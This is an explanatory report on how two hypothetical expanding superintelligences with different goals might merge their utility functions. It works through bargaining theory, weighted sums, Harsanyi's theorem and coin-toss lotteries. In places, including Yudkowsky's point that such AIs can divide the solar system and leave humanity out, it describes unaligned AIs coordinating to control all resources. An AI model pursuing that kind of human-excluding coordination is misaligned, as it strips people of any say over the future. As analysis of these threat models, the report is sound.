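# Merging utility functions when two expanding AIs meet

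## What does it mean for two AIs to merge their utility functions?

A merger of utility functions is a hypothetical agreement between two AIs with different goals. The AIs replace themselves with, or rewrite themselves into, an agent that pursues a single compromise between those goals, instead of fighting or staying on opposite sides of a border. Writers on the far future mainly discuss the case where two very powerful AIs have expanded through space from different starting points until their territories meet. Nobody has observed such a merger, and the literature consists largely of mailing-list posts, blog essays and some theory borrowed from economics.

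The best-known version comes from *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He supposes that humans make an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy make one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet in the middle. War would be destructive and risky for both, and a peace treaty could give each half the universe. But superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that trusted each other could instead merge into one that shared the values of both parents "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI 40%, and both know and accept these odds. Both then overwrite their own programming with that of a "child" they have agreed on beforehand, which starts converting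 the universe to paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Alexander called this a values handshake, and "value handshake" is now a common name for it. The essay appeared on April Fools' Day and is openly speculative. The handshake is one of five ingredients in its argument that superintelligences in many universes would join a single pact, but the two-AI scenario does not depend on the rest. The least precise part of the scenario is the "60-40 mix", which has two very different readings. It could mean that 60% of the available matter becomes paperclips, or that the child cares about paperclips and thumbtacks in the ratio 60 to 40.

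How much weight each AI's goals get in the merged utility function depends on the AIs' relative power rather than on fairness. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik wrote that compromise bargains are "necessarily weighted by power". He meant this as a description of how bargains turn out, not an endorsement.

### Two firms, two AIs

Wei Dai (2008) made the proposal ten years before it was named, in *trade or merge?*, a post to SL4 (a mailing list about superhuman AI). The post begins with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organization have different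 interests from its owners.

Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but without the main drawback of merging. They can build a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A merged company has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, whereas the two parent AIs only have to check, while they are building the new AI, that it will pursue the function they agreed on. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything.

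The post is only a few paragraphs long and takes the weighted average as given. Dai returned to that assumption within two months, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), and found cases where it fails.

Below, "joint construction" means that both parties watch a third AI being built, then hand over their assets to it and shut down. Dai also described a route for minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves, in which each member of a group rewrites itself to maximize the same combined utility function. Dai thought this should work just as well, as long as someone, such as a trusted third party, can enforce and verify the agreement. But Dai also asked who the third party would be once only two such groups are left, as when two AIs meet between galaxies. Alexander's pair, who overwrite their own programming, seem to be using self-rewriting rather than joint construction.

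Joint construction produces one agent, while self-rewriting produces two machines with the same goal, which are not automatically one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a small example in which two agents share a utility function and each chooses 0 or 1. If each makes its best reply to the other's choice, they may both settle on 1, but they may also both settle on 0, because neither can improve the outcome by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two machines with a shared goal therefore still need some coordination to act as one agent, but superintelligences that can negotiate a merger can presumably also agree on which outcome to choose, so the difference is probably small.

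(Engineers already "merge" AI models by averaging the parameters, also called weights, of two neural networks. That is a different operation. Nothing about it guarantees that the resulting model pursues a compromise between two sets of goals, and "weight" has another meaning here, which the next part explains.)

### Utility, expected utility and the weighted sum

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it compares expected utilities, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella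 has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, because expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

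An agent's preferences over gambles determine the gaps between the utilities it assigns to outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function. An AI can therefore have a utility function in this sense without storing a table of numbers. A merger requires somewhat more, since the parties must put the compromise into the successor in a form both can inspect.

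Utility need not be proportional to resources. Most people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a 50% chance of slightly more than two million, as the LessWrong entry *utility function* points out, because the second million adds less to their lives than the first. An agent with linear utility values each extra unit of resources equally, so it is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a 50% chance of 100. Paperclip maximizers in thought experiments usually have linear utility, although the theory doesn't require this.

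How should one machine serve two such functions? Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players, who might be people, companies or states, building a machine to act for both of them. They need some way to express how much the machine will prioritize each player. The obvious candidate is a weighted sum,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the players' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ are the numbers that multiply them. Bargaining can then concentrate on choosing the weights. (Critch goes on to reject this simple form for players who hold different beliefs about the world.) The players will also want a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

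Suppose a successor AI has three plans open to it, with these invented utilities for its two parents:

| Plan | Paperclip AI's utility | Thumbtack AI's utility | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Plan C is not Pareto-optimal, because B is better for both parents, and no choice of weights would lead the successor to pick C. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, since moving from one to the other helps one parent and hurts the other. The successor's choice between them depends on the weights, and it picks A whenever the paperclip AI's weight is above 0.4.

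### Why there is no common scale

One difficulty with the table is that neither AI's preferences determine how large its numbers should be. The traveller's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could just as well be 1, 4 and 5, since both sets lead to the same choices among all possible gambles. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive number, or adding any number to it, doesn't change the agent's choices.

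This freedom is harmless for one agent acting alone, but it can change which plan scores highest in a weighted sum of two agents' utilities. Multiplying the thumbtack AI's column by ten gives 30, 50 and 40 and leaves the AI's preferences unchanged. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, plan A now scores 16.8 and plan B scores 23, so the successor switches from A to B. Cutting the thumbtack AI's weight from 0.4 to 0.04 would restore the old decision. A weight therefore both converts one side's units into the other's and expresses priority, so the parties have to say how they are measuring each utility function before a weight of 0.6 means anything.

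Philosophers and economists know this as the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we cannot assume that a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob, any more than we can equate an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains that adding up utilities requires a common unit but no common zero point, because shifting one side's zero adds the same amount to every plan's total and so never changes which plan wins. Harsanyi believed that people can make rough comparisons of this kind because the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, though they should expect bigger mistakes with people from very different cultures. It is hard to see how that would help here, since a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI may have no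 psychology in common, and there is no neutral unit for comparing the value of a paperclip with that of a thumbtack.

The two AIs could still adopt a convention for scaling their utilities, such as giving each side's worst possible outcome the value 0 and its best the value 1. They would then have to agree on the convention as well as the weights, because the same weights under a different convention could produce a different universe.

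Even with the units settled, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 need not split resources 60-40. Suppose each unit of matter gives utility 1 to the paperclip AI if it becomes paperclips, or utility 1 to the thumbtack AI if it becomes thumbtacks. With these weights, every unit adds 0.6 to the successor's total as paperclips but only 0.4 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips. If Alexander's "60-40 mix" is a pair of weights, it leads to this result, though the thumbtack AI surely expected some thumbtacks when it agreed.

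### War, partition, trade and merger

Two expanding AIs have at least four ways to deal with each other. In a war, each keeps its goals and the winner takes what is left. Under a partition treaty, they divide the territory and each pursues its own goals on its own side. A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI called Consensus-1 limits one rival to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and has robotic police to deal with violators. The police are necessary because the rivals' goals have not changed.

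After a partition, the AIs can also keep trading resources or services across the border whenever both gain, but they must continue to spend resources on the bargaining and enforcement Dai describes. Merger is the only one of the four options that changes what the parties want (or replaces the parties). After a merger there is no border to police, because no opposing party remains.

From the outside, a partition can look much like a merger. Some years before Dai's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: One or more AIs??*, published a letter he had written in May 2003 about one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. If the two are roughly equal, he wrote, they might split the solar system between them to avoid the damage of hostilities. To human eyes this "might not look very different from a single AI" that wanted both. Yudkowsky used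 this partition to argue that several AIs indifferent to humans protect humans no better than one does, since they can make a fair deal among themselves and leave humanity out. If every piece of matter suits both products equally well, a partition and a suitable compromise function could produce the same objects.

A merger is possible only if three conditions hold. Each AI must be able to verify what the other becomes, or what the two have built together. The two must be comparably strong. Their goals must also be stable, so that each AI still wants what it bargained for when the deal takes effect.

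The later arguments use a simple numerical example, which is this report's own. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI meet over 100 units of resources, each equally good for making either product. If they fight, the paperclip AI wins with probability 0.6, and both know this. The war destroys 20 units, the winner takes the remaining 80, and the loser gets nothing. Both AIs have linear utility, and by convention each assigns utility 1 to a unit of resources turned into its own product. The paperclip AI therefore expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 from a war, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 80 = 32. These two numbers form the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get if they make no deal. They sum to 80, whereas 100 units would be available without a war.

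## Why would they merge instead of fighting or drawing a border?

The argument against war comes from the study of wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fight wars even though wars are destructive. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over, and both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and keep what the war consumed. So an explanation of a war between rational sides has to show what stopped them from making a deal, not just that each side expected to gain.

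### Why a deal beats fighting

Fearon illustrates the point with two people who can divide $100 in any way they both accept. Either can also start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each person. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives one person between $31 and $69 and the other the rest leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range.

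War over their 100 units is worth 48 units to the paperclip AI and 32 to the thumbtack AI. The paperclip AI therefore gains from any deal that gives it more than 48. The thumbtack AI gains from any deal that leaves it more than 32, so the paperclip AI must get less than 68. Any split that gives the paperclip AI between 48 and 68 units is better than war for both.

In Fearon's general formula, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where p is the first side's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of fighting, as fractions of what is at stake. Here p is 0.6. The war lowers what the paperclip AI can expect from 60 units to 48, a cost of 0.12, and lowers what the thumbtack AI can expect from 40 to 32, a cost of 0.08. The range is exactly as wide as the two costs added together, so there is a range whatever the odds are. If the paperclip AI had a 95% chance of winning, war would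 be worth 76 and 4 units, and both would still prefer any split that gave the paperclip AI between 76 and 96. (Two sides that are both too optimistic about winning may fail to see any such range.)

A war between superintelligences might destroy much more than a fifth of the resources. *The Hour I First Believed* adds dangers that human wars mostly lack. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could finish it off, and the loser might have a scorched-earth strategy, such as triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. In the formula, these dangers count as greater losses from war. If war destroyed 70 of the 100 units, fighting would be worth only 18 units to the first AI and 12 to the second, so both would prefer any deal that gave the first between 18 and 88. A more destructive war makes it easier to find a deal that both prefer, but it also leaves them more to haggle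 over.

Fearon's result also requires that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed payoff of the same average size. An AI with linear utility meets this condition, but not every AI does. Suppose each AI's utility were the square of the resources it controls, so that it cared disproportionately about getting everything. War would then be as good as a guaranteed 62 units for the paperclip AI and 51 for the thumbtack AI. Those add up to more than the 100 units available, so no split would satisfy both.

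Even these two AIs can do better than war by drawing lots for the whole 100 units, with a 60% chance for the paperclip AI. Each has the same chance of winning as in a war, but the prize is 100 units instead of 80. Lotteries also work for indivisible prizes, and Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided wars by using them to allocate construction contracts. But the loser of the draw has to hand everything over without a fight. Powell (2006) therefore argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation of war but a case of the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would gain by breaking it later.

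Most human decision-makers dislike risk, which gives them another reason to make a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers long-term agreements in which the United States and China divide future resources before either knows which of them would otherwise dominate. In its example, each country has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a treaty that gives each of them 5,000. Both would still accept an even split if one had a 92% chance of winning.

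An AI with linear utility would value the same gamble at 5,000.5 units and would very slightly prefer it to the treaty. Two such AIs gain nothing from certainty itself, so they gain from peace only what the war would have wasted, which is 20 units in the 100-unit example.

### What a merger could add to a border

The AIs don't need to merge to avoid war. They could draw a border that gives the paperclip AI 60 units and the thumbtack AI 40, which is inside the bargaining range and leaves each 25% better off than war. If the matter suits both products equally well, merging would gain them nothing over this border, because a merged successor could only make the same 60 units of paperclips and 40 of thumbtacks.

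Maintaining a border takes resources, though. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) points out that powers without enforceable commitments keep losing resources to arms races, monitoring and other preparations for hostility. Suppose each AI has to spend 5 units on guarding the border. They end up with 55 and 35 units, which is still better than war, but a merger could save the 10 units they spend on watching each other. Dai had this saving in mind in 2008. If guarding took more than 20 units in total, at least one of them would do better by fighting.

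The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept peace among themselves using the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves.

How large the saving is depends on how cheaply two AIs could keep a treaty without merging. Forethought, writing about states, describes several ways to do it:

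- The two sides grow in step, each able to see what the other is doing and to retaliate against small violations before any single one becomes decisive.
- They agree only on resources they expect to use in the next 20 years or so, and negotiate again near the end of that period.
- Each hands some decisions to AI systems that will punish violations, including violations by its own side.
- They jointly build an independent force, run by AI systems, that is strong enough to deter either of them from breaking the deal.

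Forethought puts merging at the end of this list and describes a milder form of it than Dai does. The two sides begin by centralizing functions they both have, as European Union members did with trade policy and, for many of them, currency.

A jointly built police force is a problem for Dai's argument. If two AIs can build a successor together and verify that it will pursue a compromise utility function, they can presumably also build a police force together and verify that it will defend a border. The technology that makes merger possible would therefore also reduce the resources needed to police a border, perhaps to a small amount, and each AI would keep its own goals.

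The other claimed security advantage is that a merged AI would present "a completely unified front" to a third party, in the words of *The Hour I First Believed*. Two AIs on either side of a border could form an alliance instead. They could also jointly build defences that neither would build alone. If a defensive system takes 15 units of resources and saves each AI 10, neither will build it by itself, but both gain if they each contribute half. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a similar case for funding shared goals jointly, and warns that highly fragmented governance can lose the gains. It adds that people whose values diverged entirely would have no shared goals to fund. Paperclip and thumbtack AIs are nearly in that position, but both want to survive the third party.

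If the two AIs only formed an alliance, either could still make a separate peace with an invader. For example, an invader might offer the thumbtack AI 50 units to stand aside while it attacks the paperclip AI, and the thumbtack AI, which has only 40, would be tempted. A merged AI has no thumbtack faction to bribe. This seems to be an advantage of merging, but only if the two AIs expect to meet a third party strong enough to matter.

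### Putting each resource to its best use

The example has so far assumed that all matter is equally good for both products. Suppose instead that the first 50 units can each become either 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and the other 50 can each become either 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. A naive treaty might split each half 60-40. The paperclip AI gets 30 units of each kind and makes 60 + 30 = 90 paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets 20 units of each kind and makes 20 + 40 = 60 thumbtacks.

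A merged successor could use each half for the product it suits best, which gives 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. Both parents do better than under the naive treaty, but the thumbtack AI gains much more. If the paperclip AI objects, the successor can also turn 12.5 units of the second half into paperclips, which makes both totals 25% higher than under the treaty.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
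|---|---|---|
| Each half split 60-40 | 90 | 60 |
| Each half used for what it makes best | 100 | 100 |
| The same, but with 12.5 units of the second half moved to paperclips | 112.5 | 75 |

The benefit comes from specialization, and the AIs could get the same numbers without merging. They could draw the border between the two halves, with the paperclip AI taking the first half and the thumbtack AI the second, and make 100 of each. Or they could start from the naive treaty and trade the thumbtack AI's 20 units of the first half for the paperclip AI's 30 units of the second. If the thumbtack AI accepts 17.5 units instead of 30, they reach the last row of the table.

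One reply to Dai's proposal generalizes this to the claim that merging is equivalent to efficient bargaining in the economist Ronald Coase's sense. Coase argued that if nothing hinders bargaining and it is clear who owns what, people will keep making exchanges until no further exchange would benefit everyone involved, regardless of who owned what at the start. The result is Pareto-optimal, and a good merger can't do better than that. On this view, merging is useful exactly to the extent that something hinders bargaining.

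### Opportunities that a treaty does not cover

Bargaining between humans is often costly, and Coase used this to explain why firms exist. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Coase's work, gives the example of an ice cream shop that would have to negotiate a new contract with each worker for each day's tasks. It is cheaper to employ people for longer and decide the tasks as they come up.

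The choice between a merger and a treaty closely resembles a question that the economists Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman took up in 1983. Hart (2016) recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that they wanted to know why one firm would ever buy another when it could do business with it through a contract. They reasoned that no contract can cover everything that might matter, so someone has to decide whatever it leaves open. Hart calls the right to do so a residual control right. A firm that buys another gets these rights over both firms' assets, which is sometimes more efficient than leaving them with separate owners and sometimes less. In Grossman and Hart's model, the main drawback of a merger is that the managers who lose control have less reason to invest effort in the business.

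Two AIs that merged would avoid this drawback, because every part of the successor would work toward the same goal. They might also escape the limit on how large an organization can usefully become. Coordination costs among human employees grow faster than the company does, and Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AIs as capable as humans would remove much of this obstacle.

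The case for merger is strongest where the future holds opportunities that a treaty doesn't cover. Suppose that after the AIs have drawn their border, someone discovers a process that reverses what each half is good for. If neither AI reacts, output falls to 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, whereas a merged successor would switch what each half produces. Separate AIs could swap halves, but they would have to negotiate the terms, and each would have a reason to hold out for more or to hide what it knew. One such negotiation would waste little, but a long series might waste a lot, especially over cosmic distances. A message between Andromeda and the Milky Way takes about 2.5 million years each way, so AIs that had to consult a distant decision-maker would lose a lot of time. Parts of a merged AI could act immediately because they all want the same thing.

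Some gains can't be obtained by trading later. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and they find an unexplored region of 100 units. They know the whole region will suit the same product, but they consider the two products equally likely. Each unit can make 3 of the product it suits or 1 of the other. If they divide the region equally, each AI will get either 150 or 50 of its product, so it can expect 100 on average. If they agree to use the whole region for whichever product it suits, each has a 50% chance of getting 300, so it can expect 150. They have to agree before they explore, because afterwards the unlucky AI would be giving up its 50 units for nothing.

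Like Forethought's treaty between the United States and China, this deal offers both sides a gain only while they don't know who will benefit. Forethought also explains that negotiating in stages is a poor substitute, because a side that has become stronger by the next round will demand better terms, and both sides may race to strengthen their positions beforehand.

A treaty could still cover the unexplored region with a single clause that assigns it to whichever product it suits. A treaty may work even if nobody can describe every contingency in advance. VoxEU, an economics site, reports that Hart largely abandoned the theory of residual control rights because of an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They showed that parties who can't describe future events, but can work out the possible payoffs, may be able to do just as well with a contract that has them report the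 details later. Such a contract is far too elaborate for most human firms, but that objection is weaker for superintelligences.

Yet a treaty this general begins to look like a merger. Someone has to judge which product each new resource suits best, including when a large gain in thumbtacks would mean a small loss in paperclips. If the AIs leave those judgments to a jointly built enforcer, it needs a rule for trading paperclips against thumbtacks in situations neither AI foresaw. A compromise utility function provides that rule. The AIs could still keep their own goals on their own sides of a border, where they already know what the matter is good for, and build a joint successor only for the regions neither has explored.

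## Must the merged AI maximise a weighted sum?

Most proposals for a merger assume that the compromise utility function is a weighted sum of the two originals. The main support for this assumption is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi had in mind a society choosing policies for its members, but the theorem applies equally well to two AIs designing a successor. The theorem is sound, but it is little help to them when matter is uniform and both AIs have linear utility, which is the usual set-up in thought experiments about paperclips.

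### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises. Each parent AI ranks gambles by expected utility. The successor does too, using its own utility function. The successor is also indifferent between two gambles whenever both parents are. It follows that the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of the parents' functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision.

Because the successor is indifferent between two gambles whenever both parents are, its expected utility for a gamble can depend only on the parents' expected utilities for that gamble. Suppose a fair coin decides between two gambles. Expected utility is an average, so each parent values the toss halfway between its values for the two gambles, and the successor must do the same. If the coin is biased, the averages are weighted by the probability of each gamble. The successor's utility must therefore average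 in the same way whenever the parents' utilities do, and the only functions of two numbers that behave like this are weighted sums plus a constant.

All this assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the theorem for parties that start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and show that it fails when the priors differ.

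Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir explains in *Total utilitarianism is fine* that the premise about indifference makes the successor adopt its parents' attitude to risk as well as their goals. Two AIs with linear utility are indifferent between getting 50 units each for certain and tossing a coin for all 100. Their successor must then be indifferent too, so it can't prefer the even split for being safer.

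### Laying a ruler against the frontier

A second argument for weighted sums, from the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, assumes only that the successor's policy is Pareto-optimal and that it is possible to choose between policies at random. It doesn't assume that the successor has a utility function. The post credits the result to Stuart Armstrong.

Each plan for the successor can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the paperclip AI's expected utility along the bottom and the thumbtack AI's up the side. If the AIs can pick between two plans at random, they can also reach every point on the straight line between the two points. The reachable points therefore form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. The Pareto frontier is the shape's upper right edge.

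For any weights, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and a higher sum means a parallel line further out. A successor that maximizes the sum in effect pushes this line outward and chooses the last point of the shape that it touches. Conversely, because the shape has no dents, you can lay a ruler against it at any point on the frontier so that the whole shape is on one side. The slope of the ruler gives you weights for which no other plan scores higher than the one at that point.

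If the AIs can't randomise between plans, maximising a weighted sum can rule out a Pareto-optimal plan. In the earlier table, plan A was worth 8 to the paperclip AI and 3 to the thumbtack AI, and plan B was worth 5 to each. If we add a plan D worth 6 and 4, neither A nor B is better than D for both AIs, so D is Pareto-optimal without randomising. Yet no weights would lead the successor to choose D, because it scores higher than A only if the paperclip AI's weight is below 1/3, and higher than B only if that weight is above 1/2. If the AIs can toss a coin between A and B, they lose nothing by ruling out D, because the toss is worth 6.5 to the paperclip AI and 4 to the thumbtack AI.

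The ruler may touch the shape at more than one point, though. By the theorem, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum, but other plans may tie with it.

### When the frontier is flat

With 100 units of uniform matter and linear utility, the frontier is a straight line from 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks to 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The successor makes only paperclips if the paperclip AI's weight is above 0.5, and only thumbtacks if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every split along the line ties, so the weighted sum doesn't determine which one to choose. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor turned everything into paperclips. The thumbtack AI would refuse to build that successor, since it can expect 32 units from a war.

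Every deal that both AIs prefer to war gives the paperclip AI between 48 and 68 units, so all of these deals lie in the middle of the line. With equal weights, the successor could choose one of them, but only because it would be indifferent between all possible splits, so it could just as well make 100 thumbtacks. If paperclips took 0.1% less matter than thumbtacks, it would make only paperclips.

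One formula that does produce a 60-40 mix is

0.6 ln(clips) + 0.4 ln(tacks)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, an extra paperclip adds about 0.6 divided by the number of paperclips there already are, so each one adds less than the last. The successor does best when an extra paperclip and an extra thumbtack add the same amount, that is, when 0.6/clips = 0.4/tacks. With 100 units, that happens at 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. The split of matter stays the same even if each unit makes three paperclips instead of one, because multiplying the number inside a logarithm only adds a constant.

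If the parents' utilities are logarithmic, this formula is an ordinary weighted sum, the frontier is curved, and Harsanyi's theorem poses no problem. But if the parents have linear utility, the successor is far more cautious than they are. The parents are indifferent between a 60-40 split and a lottery with a 60% chance of all paperclips and a 40% chance of all thumbtacks. The successor would prefer almost any guaranteed split to the lottery, because the lottery always leaves one of the two goods at zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

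Such caution can reduce what both parents expect to get. In the unexplored region, each unit makes 3 of whichever product the region turns out to suit, or 1 of the other. A successor that maximizes the equally weighted sum of the two logarithms would divide the region in half. Each parent could then expect only 100 of its product, instead of the 150 it could expect if the whole region made the product it suits.

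A plain weighted sum gets this right, and the weights don't have to be equal. With any weight for the paperclip AI between 1/4 and 3/4, the successor uses the region for whichever product it suits. The successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which failed with uniform matter, gives each parent an expected 150 here. Similarly, in the earlier case where each half of the matter was better for a different product, any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 yields 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. In both cases the frontier has a corner, and a range of weights leads to it. Real matter probably comes in many grades, and real AIs are unsure what they will find, so a completely flat frontier may be rare. Diminishing returns would also bend it.

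### Two AIs that each need 60% of the universe

In September 2008 Dai described a case in which no division of resources can satisfy both AIs. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. Both would get 0 if they fought a ruinous war or if each converted half the universe.

Suppose that a war would give each AI a 30% chance of success (the figure is an added assumption), since it might well ruin them both. Both would then prefer a fair coin toss for the whole universe. But a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities won't toss a coin. The sum is 1 whichever product passes 60%, so the successor pursues whichever goal is easier, even if the two goals' chances of success are 98% and 97%. If the AIs know this beforehand, the one with the harder goal will refuse to merge.

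A different utility function would not solve the problem. Let u be the successor's utility if paperclips win and v its utility if staples win. A fair coin toss is worth (u + v)/2 to the successor, which can't be higher than both u and v. If u and v are equal, the successor is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss. If they differ, it prefers the product with the higher utility. So no agent with a fixed utility function over these outcomes can strictly prefer the toss to both products, even though the toss is the only fair deal available.

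Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Dai suggested that standard decision theory describes how individuals make decisions, whereas a merged AI has to represent a group.

### Tossing the coin first

The simplest fix is to toss the coin before the successor exists. The AIs first give up their power, and then a device they both trust tosses a coin to decide whether the successor will want paperclips or staples. Either way, the successor is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. For the pair with 100 units, a 60-40 toss would be worth as much to each AI as the 60-40 border.

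The parents can even give the successor a single utility function that depends on the coin, so that it values only paperclips if the coin lands heads and only staples if it lands tails. This doesn't conflict with Dai's argument, because only the parents had a preference for tossing coins, and they have already acted on it.

Whichever AI loses the coin toss has a strong reason to back out, so both have to hand over their assets and shut down before the coin lands. Joint construction would let them do this, and no loser would then remain to object. If the AIs stayed separate, a weak loser might still grudgingly accept such a lottery.

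Vladimir Slepnev generalized the coin toss into a recipe for reaching any point on the frontier:

1. Use a weighted sum to reach the corners and the curved parts.
2. Where a weighted sum leaves a tie, add a tie-break, such as "maximize the sum, and among equal sums choose what is best for the paperclip AI". This reaches the ends of a flat stretch.
3. To reach a point inside a flat stretch, choose at random between successors of these two kinds.

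One reader thought the tie-break was unnecessary because any point on a straight edge is a mixture of the corners at its ends. Slepnev was thinking of a frontier that changes smoothly from curved to flat. The end of the flat stretch isn't a corner there, and no choice of weights makes it the only optimum. They agreed that this hardly matters if the number of options is finite.

Randomizing lets the AIs reach deals that no pair of weights singles out. One attractive deal with the two-part matter, 112.5 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks, is an example because it lies on a flat stretch of the frontier. The AIs can get these amounts on average by accepting a 75% chance of building an equally weighted successor, which makes 100 of each, and a 25% chance of building one that makes 150 paperclips and nothing else. In effect, they bargain over a probability distribution on weights rather than over a single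 pair of weights.

Sudhir questioned whether the coin was needed, since the AIs could adopt the weights at which all points on the flat stretch tie. This works if they are likely to face many different situations in which one product or the other takes fewer resources to make, as in the unexplored region. But with 100 units of uniform matter, the thumbtack AI would be relying on the arbitrary choice of a successor that doesn't care how many thumbtacks it makes.

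Another objection is that the parents have to find the fair deal and work out the odds that produce it themselves, and they then build a successor that favours whichever side wins the lottery. If the parents jointly prefer a fair toss, no possible successor in this scheme shares that preference. This is true, but it's unclear why two AIs that want only paperclips and staples would mind. They need the expected utilities they agreed on, and the lottery delivers them.

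### Giving up the independence axiom

The alternative is to build a successor that really prefers the toss. Such a successor violates the independence axiom, one of the consistency conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. The axiom requires an agent that prefers A to B to prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. Likewise, an agent that rates A and B equally must rate the two gambles equally. Suppose the successor rates paperclips and staples equally. Replacing paperclips with staples on the "heads" side of the toss should then make no difference to it, but this turns the toss into staples for certain, which it likes less.

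In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of rational agents, argued for dropping the axiom. His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job he would love in California. They decide to move there if he gets it, and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob does so well in the likely case that it seems fair for Alice to get her way if he doesn't get the job. Their choice between Atlanta and Boston now depends on what would have happened if he had got it, which the axiom forbids.

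Maximizing the product of the two people's expected utilities produces this pattern. Suppose Atlanta is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 1 and 4, and California is worth 1 and 10. Between the two eastern cities, Boston has the higher product, 4 to Atlanta's 3. But with an 80% chance of California, Atlanta is the better fallback. It gives Alice an expected utility of 1.4 and Bob 8.2, a product of about 11.5, while Boston gives them 1 and 8.8, a product of 8.8.

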